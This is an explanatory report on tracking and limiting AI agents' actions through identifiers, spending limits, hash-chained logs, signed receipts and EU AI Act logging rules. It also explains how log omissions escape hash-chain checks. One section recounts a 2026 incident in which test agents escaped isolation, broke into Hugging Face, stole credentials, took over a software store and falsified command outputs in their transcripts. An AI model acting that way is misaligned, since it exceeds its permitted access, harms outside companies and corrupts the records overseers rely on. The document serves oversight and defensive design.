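Somebody could also steal an identifier and spend its owner's budget. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges the risk of theft and compares agent identifiers to the process numbers an operating system uses to monitor programs and restrict their resources. But an operating system can enforce those restrictions because the programs depend on it for memory and processor time. AI agents on the internet don't depend on a single system in this way.

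Even within one company, an identifier may cover too many agents. The AI developer OpenAI gave many of its test agents the same login to an internal software store, where they began leaving each other messages. The login alone could not show which agent wrote a message, so outside investigators later had to search transcripts of each agent's actions to match messages to agents.

### Usage logs and spending limits

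Companies that sell online access to AI models already keep cumulative totals for billing. They typically record how many tokens, or short pieces of text, each account sends and receives. Many also let customers set a monthly spending limit.

A spending limit caps the cost of running the model, which may have little to do with how many actions the model takes or how risky they are. If an agent uses 2 cents' worth of tokens for each email, a $100 limit allows 5,000 emails. If it writes a short script to send them, all 5,000 might cost a few cents. The limit usually resets each month, and a customer with accounts at three providers has three separate limits.

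The provider often sees only the model's request for an action. The customer's software then makes the payment or sends the email, so the provider may not know whether the action happened.

Billing records still provide an independent check on a deployment's log, much as an aircraft's flight total provides one on a disk's. If the log shows no actions on a day when the provider billed the deployment for 40 million tokens, someone should find out what the agent was doing.

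### Four entries in a chained log

A hash function turns data into a short code. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry affects all the later codes.

Suppose an agent's log records how many emails it sent in each of four batches. For illustration, the code is the last two digits of

7 × previous code + number of emails,

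starting from a previous code of zero.

| Entry | Emails recorded | Original code | Code if entry 2 is changed to 3 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 87 |
| 3 | 5 | 03 | 14 |
| 4 | 18 | 39 | 16 |

If someone changes the 30 to a 3 but leaves the codes alone, the check fails at entry 2, because the code should now be 87. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes so that the check passes. But the last code would then be 16, and an auditor who had kept the original last code, 39, would notice the change.

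Suppose the agent sent another 50 emails between entries 2 and 3, and nothing recorded them. The codes are still 12, 14, 03 and 39, so every check passes, including the auditor's. The log's total is 65 emails, but the agent sent 115.

A real log would use a much stronger function, such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 code, so changes are harder to hide, but this does not help find the 50 missing emails.

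Deleting entry 4 would leave a valid chain of three. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found this weakness in a short test of a chained log. The check caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that lets operators store the latest code outside the system, and states that only such a copy can expose a complete rewrite. If the operator keeps both the log and the copy, outsiders still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for append-only logs.

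*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the chain's failure is what the four-entry example predicts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its system protects the events it records but does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it.

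A log can more easily prove that a system exceeded its action limit than that it stayed within it. If the limit is 10,000 actions, 10,001 genuine entries prove that the system exceeded it. But 9,000 genuine entries don't prove that it stayed within the limit, because some actions may not have been logged.

Processing time is a poor reason not to keep a chained log. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core, which is 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list but still fast enough to log 10,000 actions in less than a quarter of a second. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports that all its checks on a request take about 174 microseconds, or about 0.02 per cent of a one-second model call. The designers ran that test on a laptop and did not try it with thousands of agents.

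### Making unlogged actions fail

Web security offers a way to make a log more complete. A secure website shows browsers a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that the site controls its address. A careless or hacked authority could issue a certificate to an impostor, so authorities submit certificates to public append-only logs, where website owners can search for ones they never requested. The major browsers generally reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with proof of submission.

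The logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so anyone can check that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries with about 30 hashes. A log's operator could still show different versions to different people, so independent monitors need to compare what they have seen.

An action budget could use the same rule as the browsers. A bank would make an agent's payment only if the request included a signed receipt showing that the counter had deducted the payment from the budget. An agent that bypassed the counter would have no receipt, so its payment would fail. Requiring a receipt before payment is much better than asking for the agent's log afterwards.

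The arrangement would be harder to introduce than certificate logs were. A few browser makers could impose their rule on nearly every website, but agents use thousands of services, most of which have no reason to require a receipt. A budget counter also has to block any action beyond the limit, whereas certificate logs accept any number of valid entries. Banks and telephone companies would be sensible starting points, since Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most useful for large financial transactions and for contacting people.

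### Records of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how well two technically skilled companies could use their records to find out who had done what.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, when its monitoring system linked several security signals. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes rebuilding the timeline in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. A later company account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, gives a figure of about 17,600 actions, which the company had reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox,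 a rented computing environment the agents had used.

On 16 July, however, Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether a provider was hosting it. The company was like a reviewer with a detailed list of flights but no serial number for the disk.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data were safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. Its investigation had also found an OpenAI server name and the same third-party account. Identifying the agents therefore took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and required comparing both companies' evidence.

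OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software store had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, and similar tests resumed on 7 July. More logging might not have changed these decisions. For an action budget to work, the counter should block the next action without waiting for somebody to interpret an alert.

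OpenAI then gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. Missing times would matter for a budget if the limit or the assumed risk had changed during the test, because nobody could tell which figure applied to which action.

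METR found that AI agents had falsified commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In one trial's transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. METR did see false entries, so the two accounts agree only if the graders and monitors used different records, or if OpenAI meant that no agent had altered an entry after it was written. A hash chain would not have caught the false entries, because they were already false when they went into the log.

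### Objections to joining records

A budget shared between companies needs some common record, and companies have good reasons to resist one. Agents' logs may contain private messages, customer names and business plans, and the times and types of actions alone may identify a user. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal a database linking identifiers to people, and that overreaching governments could force companies to reveal who used a system.

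These are strong arguments against pooling whole logs, but the budget entries described earlier don't need to include private content. With fixed quotas, each company could keep its own count, let an independent auditor inspect it, and make a shared entry only when it transfers part of its quota to another company.

Even totals could reveal trade secrets, since a competitor might infer from a sudden rise in payments that a new product is selling well. An auditor could confirm that a company is within its quota without publishing the figure. The Hugging Face investigation gives some reason to think such checks can work. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some figures as commercially sensitive, but METR said it had lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in its report. However, OpenAI chose to cooperate and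 decided what METR could examine. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models themselves.

Cost is a stronger objection to reading logs than to writing them. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. Its researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents made errors that took time to notice. A running total avoids most of this work if the counter checks each action as it happens. An auditor then needs to trace only a sample of those actions back to the bank or email provider.

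Concentration of control is a harder problem. Whoever runs the counter could stop every agent that depends on it, or give its own products a larger share of the budget. If several organisations ran counters with separate quotas, no single failure or decision would stop every agent, but someone would still have to divide the budget. This is a good reason to limit shared budgets to actions that could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend only limited trials of identifiers, and would still let systems without them use services.

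### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that only answers a shop's emails would probably fall outside this class. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
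|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Other laws, especially data protection laws, may change the six-month minimum.

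None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

None of the three articles requires a cumulative count across deployers. Fifty deployers could each keep perfect logs for the required time without anyone knowing the total. Article 72 comes closest to joining their records. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs, including data from deployers, but it doesn't require a running total of actions either.

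Six months may also be too short. If a budget lasts two years, a company could lawfully delete most of the entries before the budget runs out. The company would still have the balance, but nobody could correct it if the amounts deducted for past actions had to be revised. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the private contents of old entries but keeps a record of each decision, and its hash chain can still be checked afterwards. That would preserve most of the information needed for a budget, although the remaining details might still count as personal data.

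Such rules may not cover tests inside an AI company at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not reach the internal model that carried out most of the attack. The logging duties probably have a similar gap, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system's release.

### Models that anyone can run

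An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download the files, run as many copies as they like, and keep no log. The developer doesn't bill for this use, has no record of it, and can't recall the files or withdraw a copy's budget.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate the attack after commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. This use was legitimate, and no provider's count would have included it.

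Banks, email providers and other services could still count the actions that reach them. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could slow requests without an identifier, and that an automated scheme could issue identifiers to people who run their own models. But an agent could use a person's account and pass as human, or spread its actions over many services so that each receives only a few. So a shared budget can cover open-weight models only at services that demand a receipt from every customer who might be using an agent, including customers who say they are not.
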